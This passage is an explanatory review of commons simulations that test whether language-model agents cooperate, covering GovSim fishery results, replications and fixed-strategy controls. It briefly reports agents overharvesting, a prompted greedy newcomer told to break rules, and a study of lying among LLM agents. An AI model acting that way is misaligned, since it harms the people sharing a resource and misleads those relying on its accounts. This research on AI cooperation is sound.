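# Agent-Based Commons Simulations as a Test of Cooperation Among AI Systems: The Effects of Exclusion, Observation Noise, Turn Order and Starting Conditions

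## What a commons simulation is and what its designer decides

A commons simulation is a computer program in which several simulated agents draw on a shared resource that regrows unless they take too much of it. The resource may stand for fish in a lake, grass on a pasture or clean water in a river. Researchers have long used these programs to study how people manage natural resources. They now also use them to study whether AI systems cooperate, by having a language model or another AI system play each agent and watching how long the resource lasts. The result also depends on the simulation's designer, who decides in advance who may use the resource, what each agent sees, who goes first and how much everyone starts with.

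These programs are agent-based models, which simulate many individuals, each acting on its own rules. Researchers build them to see what happens to the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) traces the method to work on segregation and cooperation in the 1970s and 1980s. The political scientist Robert Axelrod recalls one of those early models in *Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences* (2005). In it, a family moves house only if more than a third of its immediate neighbours differ from it, for instance in race. Families start in random places, no rule requires segregation, and every family tolerates a fairly mixed street, yet sharply segregated neighbourhoods form. Epstein (1999) describes the standard experiment, in which researchers place a varied population in an environment, let its members interact by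 simple local rules, and see whether the pattern in question forms.

A common-pool resource, or commons, is a resource that is difficult to keep users out of and in which whatever one user takes is gone for the others. *Simulating Common Pool Resource Management Experiments with Adaptive Agents* (Deadman, Schlager and Gimblett, 2000) takes this definition from the economics of fisheries, forests and groundwater. Software can have the same structure. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online service that many AI assistants query on behalf of different users. Each assistant can send requests as fast as possible or hold back, and if too many rush, the service slows down for everyone.

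A user who takes more from a commons keeps the whole gain but bears only a fraction of the resulting loss. Deadman and his co-authors modelled their simulation on laboratory experiments that quantified this problem. Eight people divided tokens between a private investment with a constant return and a shared one that paid less per token the more the group put in. The group would earn the most with a total of 36 tokens in the shared investment. If each person instead chose what was best for themselves given the others' choices, the total would be 64, and the group would earn 39 percent of the extra income that the shared investment could yield.

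### The capped-doubling model

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents a simpler model of the same conflict, built for the GovSim platform, that readers can work through by hand. A lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the fishers take their catch, and whatever remains doubles, up to that limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and nobody can fish again.

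If the stock at the start of a month is *h* tons and the total catch is *x* tons, then *h* − *x* tons remain after the harvest, and they grow to 2(*h* − *x*) or to 100, whichever is smaller. The stock regains its earlier level if 2(*h* − *x*) ≥ *h*, or *x* ≤ *h*/2. So the sustainability threshold, the largest total catch that does not shrink the stock, is always half the stock. When the lake is full, that is 50 tons, or 10 each for five fishers. Catching less than this from a full lake does not make the next month's stock any larger. A catch of 40 leaves 60 tons, which would double to 120, but the stock is capped at 100.

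Now let each of the five take 12 tons, or split what is left if there is too little.

| Month | Stock at start | Total catch | Left in the lake | After regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Each fisher ends with 32 tons. At 10 tons a month, each would have had 120 after a year. The stock falls quickly because the monthly doubling also doubles any shortfall. The lake is 20 tons down after the first month and 60 after the second. Even a total catch of 51 tons a month, one ton over the threshold, empties the lake in the sixth month if nobody adjusts. The stock also recovers quickly if the fishers cut their catch early. If each fisher takes 7 tons a month, the stock rises from 80 tons back to 100 in two months.

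A fisher can gain by taking more than 10 tons because the whole group shares the resulting loss. Suppose one fisher takes 11 while the other four take 10. The next month starts at 98 tons, and the group has to limit its catch to 48 to restore the full stock. The extra ton therefore reduces the next catch by 2 tons. If all five share that reduction equally, the fisher who took the extra ton loses 0.4 and is 0.6 ahead, while the group as a whole is a ton worse off. A sole owner of the lake would bear the full 2-ton loss and so would not take the extra ton. In the last month of a simulation with a known end, even this small deterrent disappears because there is no later catch to lose.

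### The prisoner's dilemma

Many experiments on cooperation leave out the stock and keep only the conflict. Their usual form is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. With the most common payoffs, the player choosing the row receives:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, each gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

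Repeating the game changes the players' incentives because each can respond to the other's earlier moves. The best-known strategy for doing this is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Against it, a player who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, while a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. With these payoffs, steady cooperation does at least as well as either strategy if the chance of another round is at least two thirds.

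The incentive to defect returns when players know which round is the last. Both have reason to defect in that round, so they have no future cooperation to protect in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), revised in October 2025, notes that this argument requires great certainty about the other player's rationality and that real players rarely behave as it predicts. Most current studies avoid a known final round by ending the game at a random point.

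A player who retaliates in the two-player prisoner's dilemma hurts only the defector, but a fisher who retaliates by taking more fish from the lake also hurts all the other fishers, including those who kept to their 10 tons.

### Three kinds of agent

A fixed-strategy agent follows a rule that the researcher has written down, such as tit for tat or "take 10 tons". It needs almost no computation, and anyone can read the rule and check why a result came out as it did. Simulations with such agents cannot establish whether anyone would choose those rules. A rule's success also depends heavily on which other rules are in the population. Tit for tat, for example, won both of the computer tournaments that Axelrod organised around 1980, but finished only fourteenth of fifty when other researchers staged a close copy of them some two decades later. The agents of Deadman and colleagues are a borderline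 case, because each switches among up to sixteen written rules according to which would have earned the most so far, but cannot invent new ones.

Learning agents start without a good rule and acquire one inside the simulation through reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when reward follows them. Researchers can use them to find out what an environment rewards, including behaviour its designer never thought of, but the learned rules can be hard to interpret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes strategies, some of them small neural networks, that researchers trained against a large library of prisoner's dilemma programs. One of them would have beaten tit for tat in either of Axelrod's tournaments. It is hard to work out what such a strategy would do at a given moment, so researchers rely on statistics such as how often it returns cooperation. Because the strategies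 were trained against one particular library, the result is weak evidence about agents trained elsewhere.

An LLM agent receives a description of its situation in words, and a large language model produces its choice. The agent's behaviour reflects what the model absorbed in training, which is what somebody about to deploy that model wants to know about, and the agent can also bargain in plain language. But its behaviour is even harder to explain. Axelrod advised modellers to keep assumptions simple so that, when something surprising happens, they can understand everything that went into the model. Nobody can understand everything that went into a language model. When a group of LLM agents empties the lake, the cause may be greed, a misread prompt, or an inability to work out half of 80.

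Willis and colleagues get around part of this by having a language model describe a strategy in words and then turn the description into code, which plays the game. This separates the model's strategic ideas from its ability to parse each round's input, and it lets people inspect a strategy before it runs. It also makes groups of 256 practical, because the model writes each strategy only once. But the agents cannot talk, have only two actions, and cannot rethink their strategy in situations their code does not cover.

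### Four design variables

**Exclusion** is any rule or action that keeps an agent away from the resource or removes the agent from the group. For example, a rule might bar a fisher from the lake for a month after a catch above 10 tons. A resource is a commons partly because it is hard to exclude users, so a designer who makes exclusion easy also changes the kind of resource the agents share.

**Observation noise** is error in what an agent sees, either of the stock or of other agents' actions. If the lake holds 80 tons and the fishers read 100, each takes 10 tons, believing that is the sustainable share, when it is actually 8. With execution noise, an agent sees correctly and chooses to take 10 tons but takes 12. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) studies this second kind, defining noise as random errors in implementing a choice.

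An execution error and an observation error can look the same to a neighbour, who sees a catch of 12 in both cases. After an execution error, the extra fish are gone, but the agent that made the error may know it and can compensate by taking less next month. If the neighbour instead misreads a catch of 10 as 12, no extra fish have been taken, and the accused fisher doesn't know there is anything to correct.

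**Turn order** determines whether agents act at the same time or one after another, and in what sequence. GovSim's fishers choose their catches privately, the program carries out all the catches together, and everyone then learns what each took. A game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how acting in sequence can leave both players with less than they could have had. Two players take turns removing one or two bills from a stack of five one-dollar bills, and the game ends when somebody takes two or the stack runs out. If both always take one, the first player gets three dollars and the second gets two. By the same backward reasoning as before, the first player should take two bills immediately, which ends the game with nothing for the second player and three dollars unclaimed.

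**Starting conditions** cover the initial stock, the mix of strategies in the group, and each agent's endowment, or what it holds at the start. In the laboratory experiments behind the simulation of Deadman and colleagues, every participant held 10 tokens in some sessions and 25 in others. The optimal shared investment was 36 tokens, but a group of eight could put in up to 80 with the smaller endowment and 200 with the larger one. The same temptation to overinvest could therefore take the group much further past the optimum when the endowment was larger.

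### Attributing an effect to one variable

To attribute a difference in outcome to one of these variables, a researcher changes only that variable. Machine-learning researchers call this an ablation, particularly when the change removes something. Piatti and colleagues, for instance, removed the monthly discussion among their simulated fishers but kept the lake's rules the same.

Changing one feature of a commons simulation can easily change another. Five fishers who take 12 tons each empty the lake in three months. If one is expelled before the first harvest, the remaining four take 48 tons, which is under the threshold, so the lake stays full even though none of them takes less. Exclusion appears to have produced cooperation, but it has only made the group smaller. Its effect should therefore be measured against a lake that had four fishers from the beginning. Turn order raises a similar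 problem because agents who act later usually also see what the earlier ones took. To separate the effect of sequence from that of information, a designer would need a version in which agents act in turn without seeing each other's harvests.

Researchers also need to rule out chance. Most simulations contain random elements, which the program generates from a starting number called a seed. A different seed can produce a different history. Axelrod warns that a single run can mislead and recommends several dozen with identical settings before changing anything. The researcher then alters one parameter or mechanism, such as whether starting wealth is equal, and compares whole sets of runs. Researchers should report the spread of those runs along with the average. If half the lakes collapse in the first month and half last all twelve, the mean survival time is 6.5 months, even though no lake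 lasted close to that long.

A finding of no difference needs more support than researchers often give it. With five runs of each version, a fall from four surviving lakes in five to one in five is not significant at the usual 5 percent level, so a result of "no significant effect" could hide a very large effect. Five runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 45 percent, and fifty such runs lower that limit to about 6 percent. A researcher needs roughly 80 runs of each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop in survival from 80 to 60 percent. Researchers should report the range of effects that the data still allow. If every effect in that range is too small to matter, by a standard set beforehand, the null result is evidence of no meaningful effect.

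Even a precise null result means little if the outcome could not have changed. If every lake collapses in the first month, removing the discussion cannot visibly worsen the outcome, and Piatti and colleagues sensibly ran that test only on models whose groups had sustained the resource in more than a tenth of runs. A null result also means little if the agents do not register the change, as when they round what they see to the nearest ten tons and the error is only one ton. The result also holds only for the settings tested. If fishers who normally take 8 tons each take an extra ton every month, the lake stays full, but the same extra ton from fishers who normally take 10 destroys it in four months.

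## GovSim: language-model agents sharing a fishery, a pasture and a river

Piatti and colleagues gave GovSim three settings with the same arithmetic. The two besides the lake are a pasture of 100 hectares, where each flock of sheep eats one hectare a month, and a river, where each pallet of widgets a factory produces pollutes 1 percent of the water. Grass and clean water are replenished by the same rule as the fish. In the standard version, five copies of the same language model play the fishers, shepherds or factory owners, and a run lasts at most twelve months.

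### One month at the lake

At the start of each month, every fisher reads the rules, its stored memories and the current stock. The rules include an example in which a catch of 30 tons from a lake of 90 leaves 60, which grow back to 100. They also set the fisher's goal of earning as much as possible over many months. The fisher reasons step by step, then requests any amount from 0 to 100 tons without seeing the others' requests.

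The program then carries out all five requests together, so no one gains by being served first. If the requests come to more than the lake holds, it hands out the fish one unit at a time to fishers picked at random until the lake is empty. Suppose two fishers ask for 60 tons each from a full lake and the other three ask for 10 each. Those three will almost certainly get their 10 tons, and the first two will get about 35 each. If the program had served the fishers in order, the two large requests could have emptied the lake before the other three got anything.

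The agents then hold a group chat, which a mayor opens by reading out what each fisher caught. The experimenter can switch this report off to see whether agents lie about their catches, but it is on in the standard version. Each speaker writes a message, then either ends the conversation or names the next speaker. Afterwards each agent chooses what to record in its notes and draws broader conclusions from its memories. The program doesn't enforce promises, so a promise to take 10 tons carries over to the next month only through these notes. Finally, the remaining fish double.

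Piatti and colleagues used simultaneous harvesting and random allocation to remove the bias of turn order. They also gave all five agents identical instructions and tried to word them so that they suggested neither greed nor cooperation. The wording isn't perfectly neutral, because a goal of long-run income gives an agent some reason to hold back. The first harvest comes before the first conversation, so a group that empties the lake in January does so without any discussion.

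### The results of 2024

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of the three settings, for fifteen runs per model. Their results cover sixteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, although they give the number as fifteen in the text of the paper. Eleven of the sixteen never kept a resource going for twelve months, and most of those eleven used it up in the first month. The other five kept a resource going for twelve months in the following number of runs.

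| Model | Fishery (of 5) | Pasture (of 5) | River (of 5) | All (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen-110B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

GPT-4o had the highest survival rate in the paper, at 53 percent (8 of 15 runs). Fifteen runs are too few to rank the leading models, because the 95 percent confidence interval around GPT-4o's rate is 27 to 79 percent, and the next two models' rates fall well within it.

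Results also differed widely between settings, which the average obscures. GPT-4-turbo sustained the fishery in every run and the pasture in none, though the arithmetic is the same in both. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because an agent only has to keep track of fish, whereas a shepherd has to track both sheep and grass. That fits GPT-4-turbo's results, but Claude 3 Opus did slightly better with the pasture than with the fishery, and its river collapsed in the first month of every run.

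A group can also survive without using the resource well. GPT-4o's fishers kept the fishery from collapsing in all five runs but caught only about 71 tons each over the year, out of a possible 120. GPT-4-turbo's fishers caught about 109 tons each.

### Removing the conversation

When Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly discussion from simulations with the four models that had the best survival rates, the agents overused the resource by 22 percent, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. In most of the discussions, the group had agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one.

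The researchers had GPT-4-turbo sort the agents' messages by type. About 54 percent were negotiation, 45 percent were information, and 1 percent fell into a category that covered both punishing others and making excuses. One of the researchers checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 72, so they are rough. Still, the agents seem to have relied on agreements and hardly ever on threats.

The mayor announces the catches in the group chat, so anyone who removes the chat has to report them some other way. Otherwise the agents lose information about each other as well as the chance to negotiate, and either loss could cause the effect.

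### The universalization prompt

Universalization means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. Piatti and colleagues applied this by adding a sentence to each agent's memory to warn it that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a certain amount. When the lake is full, that amount is 10 tons each.

The added sentence lengthened survival by four months on average and raised each agent's total harvest by 29 units. GPT-4o went from 8 surviving runs out of 15 to all 15. Claude 3 Haiku, which had emptied every lake in the first month, now saved all five. But Llama-3-70B still lost every pasture in the first month, though it saved every lake and river.

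The improvement may not come from the moral idea, because the sentence also gives the safe catch, so agents no longer have to work out that the lake can spare 50 tons, or 10 per fisher. A fairer test would compare the original sentence with two other versions, one that only states the safe amount and one that only asks what would happen if everyone did the same.

### The greedy newcomer

In the last of these experiments, Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents share the lake for three months and then added a fifth. They instructed it to make money, disregard the lake's future and break rules if that helped. It had no information about what the others had agreed.

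Surviving runs fell from 8 of 15 to 5 of 15, and all five were fisheries. A gap of three runs could easily be chance. Earnings changed more clearly, with equality falling from 94 to 72 on a scale where 100 means everyone earns the same. This was partly because the newcomer had missed three months of harvests. In one run the paper describes, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then cut back after the others talked to it.

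The experiment differs from the baseline in more than the addition of the newcomer. The fishery prompts described the original four agents as locals who care about their village, which the baseline prompts did not, and the four spent the first three months without the newcomer. Both changes should make it easier to sustain the resource, so the experiment may understate the damage a greedy member does.

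### What the reproducibility study found

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) reran the fishery with eight of the original models, three times per set-up. Each model passed or failed the unaided test as it had before. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o lasted all twelve months, while GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and the Llama models collapsed within two. GPT-4o's average catch was 71.3 tons per fisher, against 71.4 in the original study.

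The universalization sentence also worked again. It took GPT-3.5 and both Llama-3 models from early collapse to survival in every run, but failed again with Llama-2. The size of the effect was less stable, as Llama-3-8B survived only one of five fishery runs with the sentence in the original study and all three in the replication. With so few runs, the replication is good evidence for the broad pattern but weak evidence about any particular survival rate.

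Curvo and colleagues also tested other models. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 sustained the fish population without help and caught 99.5 percent of the possible maximum. In 2024, the best open-weight model had sustained the population in two out of five runs. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month without help, but harvested it perfectly when given the universalization sentence.

Other runs mixed the two models. One GPT-4o-mini among four DeepSeek-V3 agents overfished at first and cut back after the others objected, and the lake survived every run. With two GPT-4o-minis it survived one run in three, and with three or more it never did. The GPT-4o-mini agents responded to persuasion, but when there were too many of them, few fish were left by the time the agents could talk. The model doing the persuading mattered too. With four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini, the lake collapsed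 after less than four months on average, although it had never collapsed with GPT-4-turbo alone.

### Newer models under changed rules

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) let agents see what the others had done in earlier rounds but did not let them talk. They ran 50 games in each setting with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mid-sized model of 2026. Their survival percentages appear to be the share of the twelve rounds that the resource lasted, so they aren't comparable with the original survival rates. On that reading, when agents simply reasoned and then acted, the lake lasted about 5.6 rounds, the pasture 2.6 and the river 1.4.

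Yuan and colleagues then tested several reasoning procedures, each a set of written instructions that needed no further training. In three of them, an agent first considers what the others will do or intend. Yuan and colleagues argue that this backfires in a commons, because an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. Their results only partly support this, since one of the three procedures shortened survival but the other two lengthened it.

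The researchers' own procedure has each agent work out whether everyone is drawing on the same pool and whether they need to divide it, and then take its share. With this procedure, the resource lasted 85 percent of the rounds on average, compared with 26.5 percent for the plain agents, so conversation isn't strictly necessary for restraint. When the researchers removed the first step, the figure fell to 58 percent. They report that the agents were then dividing the whole pool among themselves, which is more than it can regrow.

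Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, kept the fishery's rules but added a description of the agents' relations, covering how favourably they regarded one another, how far they trusted one another's statements, or how they responded to one another's proposals. The researchers tested four models in groups of three and five, with five runs per condition, and combined survival, overuse and other measures into one score.

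In the groups of three, agents told that all their relations were positive scored clearly better than agents told that all were negative in 10 of 12 comparisons. Compared with giving no description, however, describing relations as positive helped some models, hurt others, and made little difference in groups of five GPT-4.1 agents. Describing relations as neutral also lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons with no description. Shen and colleagues therefore treat a neutral description as a separate intervention. An experimenter who used it as the baseline would overstate the benefit of friendly relations.

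*Demand above regrowth.* Unlike GovSim's fishers, who can always use more fish, the agents in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) have a definite need. Four households share an energy reserve for 24 rounds. Each has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day and needs 10 kWh at night, so together they are 11 kWh short each night. They can draw on the reserve, switch off some equipment or buy from the grid. They cannot talk to each other or see what the others take, and they are instructed to keep their own electricity service going.

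The reserve holds up to *K* = 60 kWh. A reserve containing *S* kWh regrows by *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*) each round, where *r* is the rate of regrowth. Regrowth is largest, at *rK*/4, when the reserve is half full. The researchers changed only *r*, so the largest possible regrowth was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh, while the need stayed at 11 kWh. They ran each version ten times with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3.

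All three models kept the reserve healthy only when regrowth could cover the need. At a regrowth of 9.17, the reserve averaged 39 to 58 percent below the half-full level over the run, depending on the model. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that this was avoidable. A planner acting for the whole group would have kept the reserve at least half full, and so would selfish households that valued each coming round at 95 percent of the one before. At 90 percent, selfish households would have run it down about as far as the worst language model did. The researchers conclude that the groups behaved like impatient optimisers.

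The results also fit a simpler description, that the agents on average asked for what they needed. In the first half of the run their combined requests averaged about 11.1 kWh, which is 1.21 times the largest possible regrowth and almost exactly the amount they were short. Asking for what they needed happened to be sustainable when regrowth could cover it, so their success in the easier versions is not evidence of restraint.

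The 53 percent survival rate thus applies to older models, and by 2025 a newer model could manage the standard fishery almost perfectly. But 2026 models still fail when they can't talk or when a sustainable harvest means going without something they need. The models that failed, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, are small versions of their families, and the original study found large differences between small and large models, so these failures don't show how the largest models of 2026 would do.

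### Unable or unwilling?

A group of agents may empty the lake because its members do not know how many fish they can take without depleting it. In that case, they need better reasoning or just to be told the sustainable catch. They may also know the limit but want more anyway, in which case they need different goals or a penalty for overfishing. Or they may be willing to hold back but expect the others to overfish, which makes restraint seem pointless. These agents need a reason to trust each other.

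Piatti and colleagues favour the first explanation. They gave the models four sets of 150 short problems, on questions such as how the stock changes and how much the group can safely take. Models that did well on these also lasted longer in the simulation. The strongest predictor was a test in which a model chose a harvest on its own, with no group discussion. Scores on it accounted for 92 percent of the variation in survival time, although no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30 percent of the time. A model's choice on that test depends on its goals as well as its arithmetic. The other tests are closer to pure calculation and accounted for 69 to 82 percent. But models that are good at arithmetic tend to be good at most things, so a correlation across models can't show that better arithmetic made them last longer.

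In the experiments of Curvo and colleagues, five GPT-4o-mini agents emptied the lake in the first month of every run, each catching exactly 20 tons, an equal share of the entire stock. A greedy agent would have little reason to stop at a fifth, and an agent planning for many months would not empty the lake at all. The model most likely divided the stock when it should have divided the regrowth. Yuan and colleagues saw the same mistake in a different model a year later. GPT-4o-mini also took exactly 10 tons a month as soon as it had the universalization sentence, which is hard to explain if it had been unwilling to limit its catch all along.

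One conversation suggests the opposite. A GPT-4o-mini agent that had taken 20 tons told a DeepSeek-V3 agent that it had hoped to get ahead, then offered to take 10 if everyone else did. This is weak evidence of greed followed by conditional cooperation, because the agent was answering a complaint and a language model's explanation of an earlier choice is not a reliable account of what produced it.

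Curvo and colleagues also rewrote the fishery, with the same mathematical structure, as a shared house whose residents must clear away rubbish before it makes the place unlivable. Eight of eleven models survived every run, compared with three of the same eleven in the fishery. The researchers suggest this may be due to loss aversion, the tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. The models' habit of dividing everything by five could also explain it, because five residents who each clear a fifth of the rubbish clean the whole house, whereas the same split of the fish empties the lake. If so, the models were no more cooperative in the house than in the fishery.

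The best evidence that willingness matters comes from the assigned relations. Groups with hostile relations usually did worse, even though a description of who likes whom doesn't change how fast fish breed. Miscalculation alone can't easily explain this, unless hostile descriptions also make the models worse at arithmetic. The result doesn't show greed either, because an agent told that its neighbours dislike it might well expect them to overfish.

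In the energy experiment, the agents saw the expected regrowth in every round, so they had less to work out than a GovSim fisher, but they still overdrew the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe only the groups' overall trajectory as impatient, because an agent that cares little about later rounds would ask for the same amount of energy as one that fails to think about them.

For the models of 2024, the evidence favours inability as the main cause, at least of the collapses in the first month. The cause is less clear for later models under scarcity, where agents may understand the resource and still put their present needs first, or doubt that the others will hold back. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by asking each agent, before it harvests, for the largest total catch the lake can sustain, and by replacing its four companions with programs that always take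 10 tons and telling the agent about the change. An agent that answers 100 tons and takes 20 has misunderstood the lake, whereas neither a miscalculation of the limit nor doubt about the others would explain why an agent that answers 50 still takes 20.

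## Fixed-strategy simulations: separating the rules of the environment from the agents' choices

In a fixed-strategy simulation, all the agents can be programs that always take the same catch. These programs don't reason, learn or change strategy, so the outcome follows from the rules of the environment, the mix of strategies and chance. Five fishers who each take 12 tons a month empty a lake of 100 tons in three months if the remaining fish double each month. If the fish tripled instead, the 40 tons left after the first catch would grow back to the limit of 100, and the fishers could continue indefinitely. The fishers behave identically in both cases, so faster regrowth accounts for the whole difference. With LLM agents, a researcher who changed the regrowth rate would also have to change the text the agents read, which would make it harder to tell how much of the result came from the regrowth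 rate and how much from the agents' response to the new text.

### A control for language-model agents

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, used fixed-strategy agents as a control for LLM agents. In their game, twenty agents share a stock representing the biosphere, and each has about five neighbours on a random network. Every agent owns polluting factories, clean factories and military units. Polluting factories deplete the biosphere each turn, as do any military units in excess of the agent's clean factories. An agent can build, convert one kind of factory into the other, and attack one neighbour per turn. The game lasts up to 40 turns, but ends early if only one agent remains or if the biosphere runs out, in which case everyone loses. The researchers led the LLM agents, all running GPT-5-mini, to believe that clean industry could restore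 the biosphere, when in fact the group could only slow its depletion.

The rules can settle much of the outcome before any agent makes a choice. Each agent starts with five polluting factories and enough clean ones to offset its military. If each polluting factory uses one unit a turn and the agents do nothing, the group uses 100 units a turn. A biosphere of 1,000 units then lasts 10 turns, one of 4,000 runs out on the last turn, and one of 10,000 still has 60 percent left at the end of the game. So the biosphere can collapse from 1,000 units without any agent being greedy, and its survival from 10,000 doesn't show that the agents held back.

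This matters for one of the paper's null results. Bhandary and colleagues told some groups how much of the biosphere was left and found that it made no difference to whether they survived. Every run that started with 2,000 units ended in extinction and every run that started with 10,000 ended with several agents alive, as would have happened with idle agents. The agents' own contribution is visible only in how much they left. Groups that started with 10,000 units kept 73 percent of the biosphere when they didn't know its size and 57 percent when they did, on either side of the idle group's 60. (The paper's abstract reports the opposite, that this information reduced depletion.)

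The researchers' rule-based agents are more active than this. One set of numbers fixes how an agent divides its factories among their possible uses. Three more numbers govern its attacks: how rich a target it prefers, how much of its military it will risk, and how likely it is to attack once it has a target. All twenty agents in a run follow the same rule, which the researchers drew at random for each run. The starting stocks were the same as in the LLM experiments.

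If almost every fixed strategy leads to the same outcome, that outcome comes from the rules of the environment. If only some strategies produce it, it depends on the agents' choices, and the researcher can check which ones. If no fixed strategy reproduces what the LLM agents do, their behaviour involves something those strategies leave out.

For each LLM experiment, Bhandary and colleagues selected the 1 percent of rule-based runs that most closely matched its resource levels and attack rates. These runs clustered around particular values of the three attack numbers and reproduced some of the overall trajectories, so those trajectories don't require language or reasoning. But the runs did not reproduce how LLM agents changed their behaviour from one prompt to another. The closest 1 percent of a large random sample may also still not be very close. And because different rules can produce the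 same curve, a match doesn't establish that the language model was following a similar rule.

Letting agents see what their neighbours owned had the largest effect in the LLM runs. Attacks nearly tripled, yet the share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 3.5 to 22.6 percent. If the agents had done nothing, about 24 percent would have remained on average over the same six starting stocks, so the informed agents preserved about as much as idle ones would have, and the uninformed agents far less. The average survival rate, 55 percent in both conditions, is a poor guide to how the runs went. Of the 48 runs without neighbour information, 39 ended in extinction, so the average must include agents that were still alive when the biosphere ran out.

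More fighting might go with a healthier biosphere because combat destroys military units that might have drained it. When an agent with 12 units attacks one with 7, each side loses 7, which removes 14 in total. Alternatively, agents who could see their neighbours may have chosen to build differently. The rule-based agents can't distinguish these explanations, because their attack rule always uses the neighbours' holdings and their building rule never does. This leaves no uninformed version to compare with the uninformed LLM agents. A rule that picked its targets blindly would provide one. If the biosphere fared much better when the rule-based agents could see their neighbours than when they couldn't, the effect would come largely from the game's rules.

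### Aksum in three equations

A simulation with fixed strategies can still be too complicated to explain. *Cooperative behavior in pre-state societies* (Vasellini, Ferrandino and colleagues, 2025) uses about twenty interacting rules to simulate Aksum, an ancient society in the highlands of northern Ethiopia. Agents move around a map based on archaeological and soil surveys, gather food, eat two units per step and have offspring once they have stored enough. Each agent is a cooperator or a defector for life. Offspring inherit their parent's type, with a 5 percent chance of switching, so the mix of cooperators and defectors changes only from one generation to the next.

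Near the old settlement sites, cooperators give away 10 percent of their food and defectors give nothing. If enough food is collected, the surrounding land becomes more fertile for everybody, but the improvement fades unless later collections also succeed. The amount required is 0.05 times the number of agents nearby plus 0.05 times the food they hold. Ten agents with 10 units each need to raise 5.5 units, and since each cooperator gives 1, six must cooperate. With only 2 units each, they need to raise 1.5 units, and since each cooperator gives 0.2, eight must cooperate. Collections therefore fail more easily when the land becomes crowded and the agents have less food.

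The researchers ran the simulation 100 times with these collections and 100 times without. The average population peaked at about 3,200 with them and 2,400 without, but settled at about 2,100 in both versions.

Vasellini, Cecconi and Vilone (2026), in *Cooperation, Defection, and the Commons*, reproduced this pattern with three equations. Let *A* be the number of cooperators, *B* the number of defectors, *N* the two together and *K* the carrying capacity, which limits how large a population the land can support. In the next generation there are

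- *aA*(1 − *N*/*K*) cooperators and
- *bB*(1 − *N*/*K*) defectors, or none of either if the result is negative.

The third equation lowers *K* by a fixed amount each generation, though never below a baseline, and raises it by a larger amount whenever at least half the population cooperates. Cooperators reproduce slightly more slowly because they give food away, so *a* is 2.860 and *b* is 2.995.

Crowding enters the first two equations in the same way, so it cancels out of the ratio of cooperators to defectors. That ratio shrinks by about 4.5 percent every generation, whatever state the land is in. Starting from 98 percent of the population, cooperators fall below half after 90 generations. The carrying capacity then sinks back to its baseline and the cooperators die out. The defectors settle at the number that replaces itself, which is the baseline times (1 − 1/*b*), or about two thirds of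 the baseline. Cooperation raises the peak population by 29 percent in the equations but doesn't change the final population, because this formula contains neither the benefit of cooperation nor the rate at which that benefit fades.

The equations have no map, and their agents don't move or store food, so these details aren't needed to explain why the population rises higher with cooperation and then returns to the same level. The map does matter for whether any cooperators remain. In the original simulation, about 40 percent of the final population still cooperates, because agents lose nothing by cooperating away from the settlement sites and some offspring switch type. The equations have neither feature, and in them cooperators vanish.

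The researchers chose the equations' parameters for illustration rather than fitting them to the simulation, so the curves match in shape but not in numbers. The 2026 paper also overstates how stable the final population is by describing it as the same across every parameter tested. In the original simulation, populations whose agents needed 3 or 4 units of food per step instead of 2 crashed to fewer than 500 and never recovered. The equations could account for this with a lower baseline for hungrier agents, but the final population clearly depends on how much food each agent needs as well as on the land.

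The original study concludes that lasting cooperation probably required a central authority. The simulation includes no authority, so it can't show that one would have helped. It also doesn't test whether cooperation is fragile, because its equations give defectors a permanently higher growth rate and give cooperators nothing to offset it. Cooperation has to collapse under those assumptions, and because the land's extra fertility then decays, cooperation leaves no lasting benefit.

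### The anonymous commons

*The Commons Test*, an undated account of 180,320 simulations by the simulation software company AnankeLabs, draws much broader conclusions from simpler agents. The company published the experiment itself, without peer review. On *The Spindle*, its research arm's page, AnankeLabs promises raw data and checking scripts for every experiment. Outsiders could use these to verify the calculations, but the design would still need independent review.

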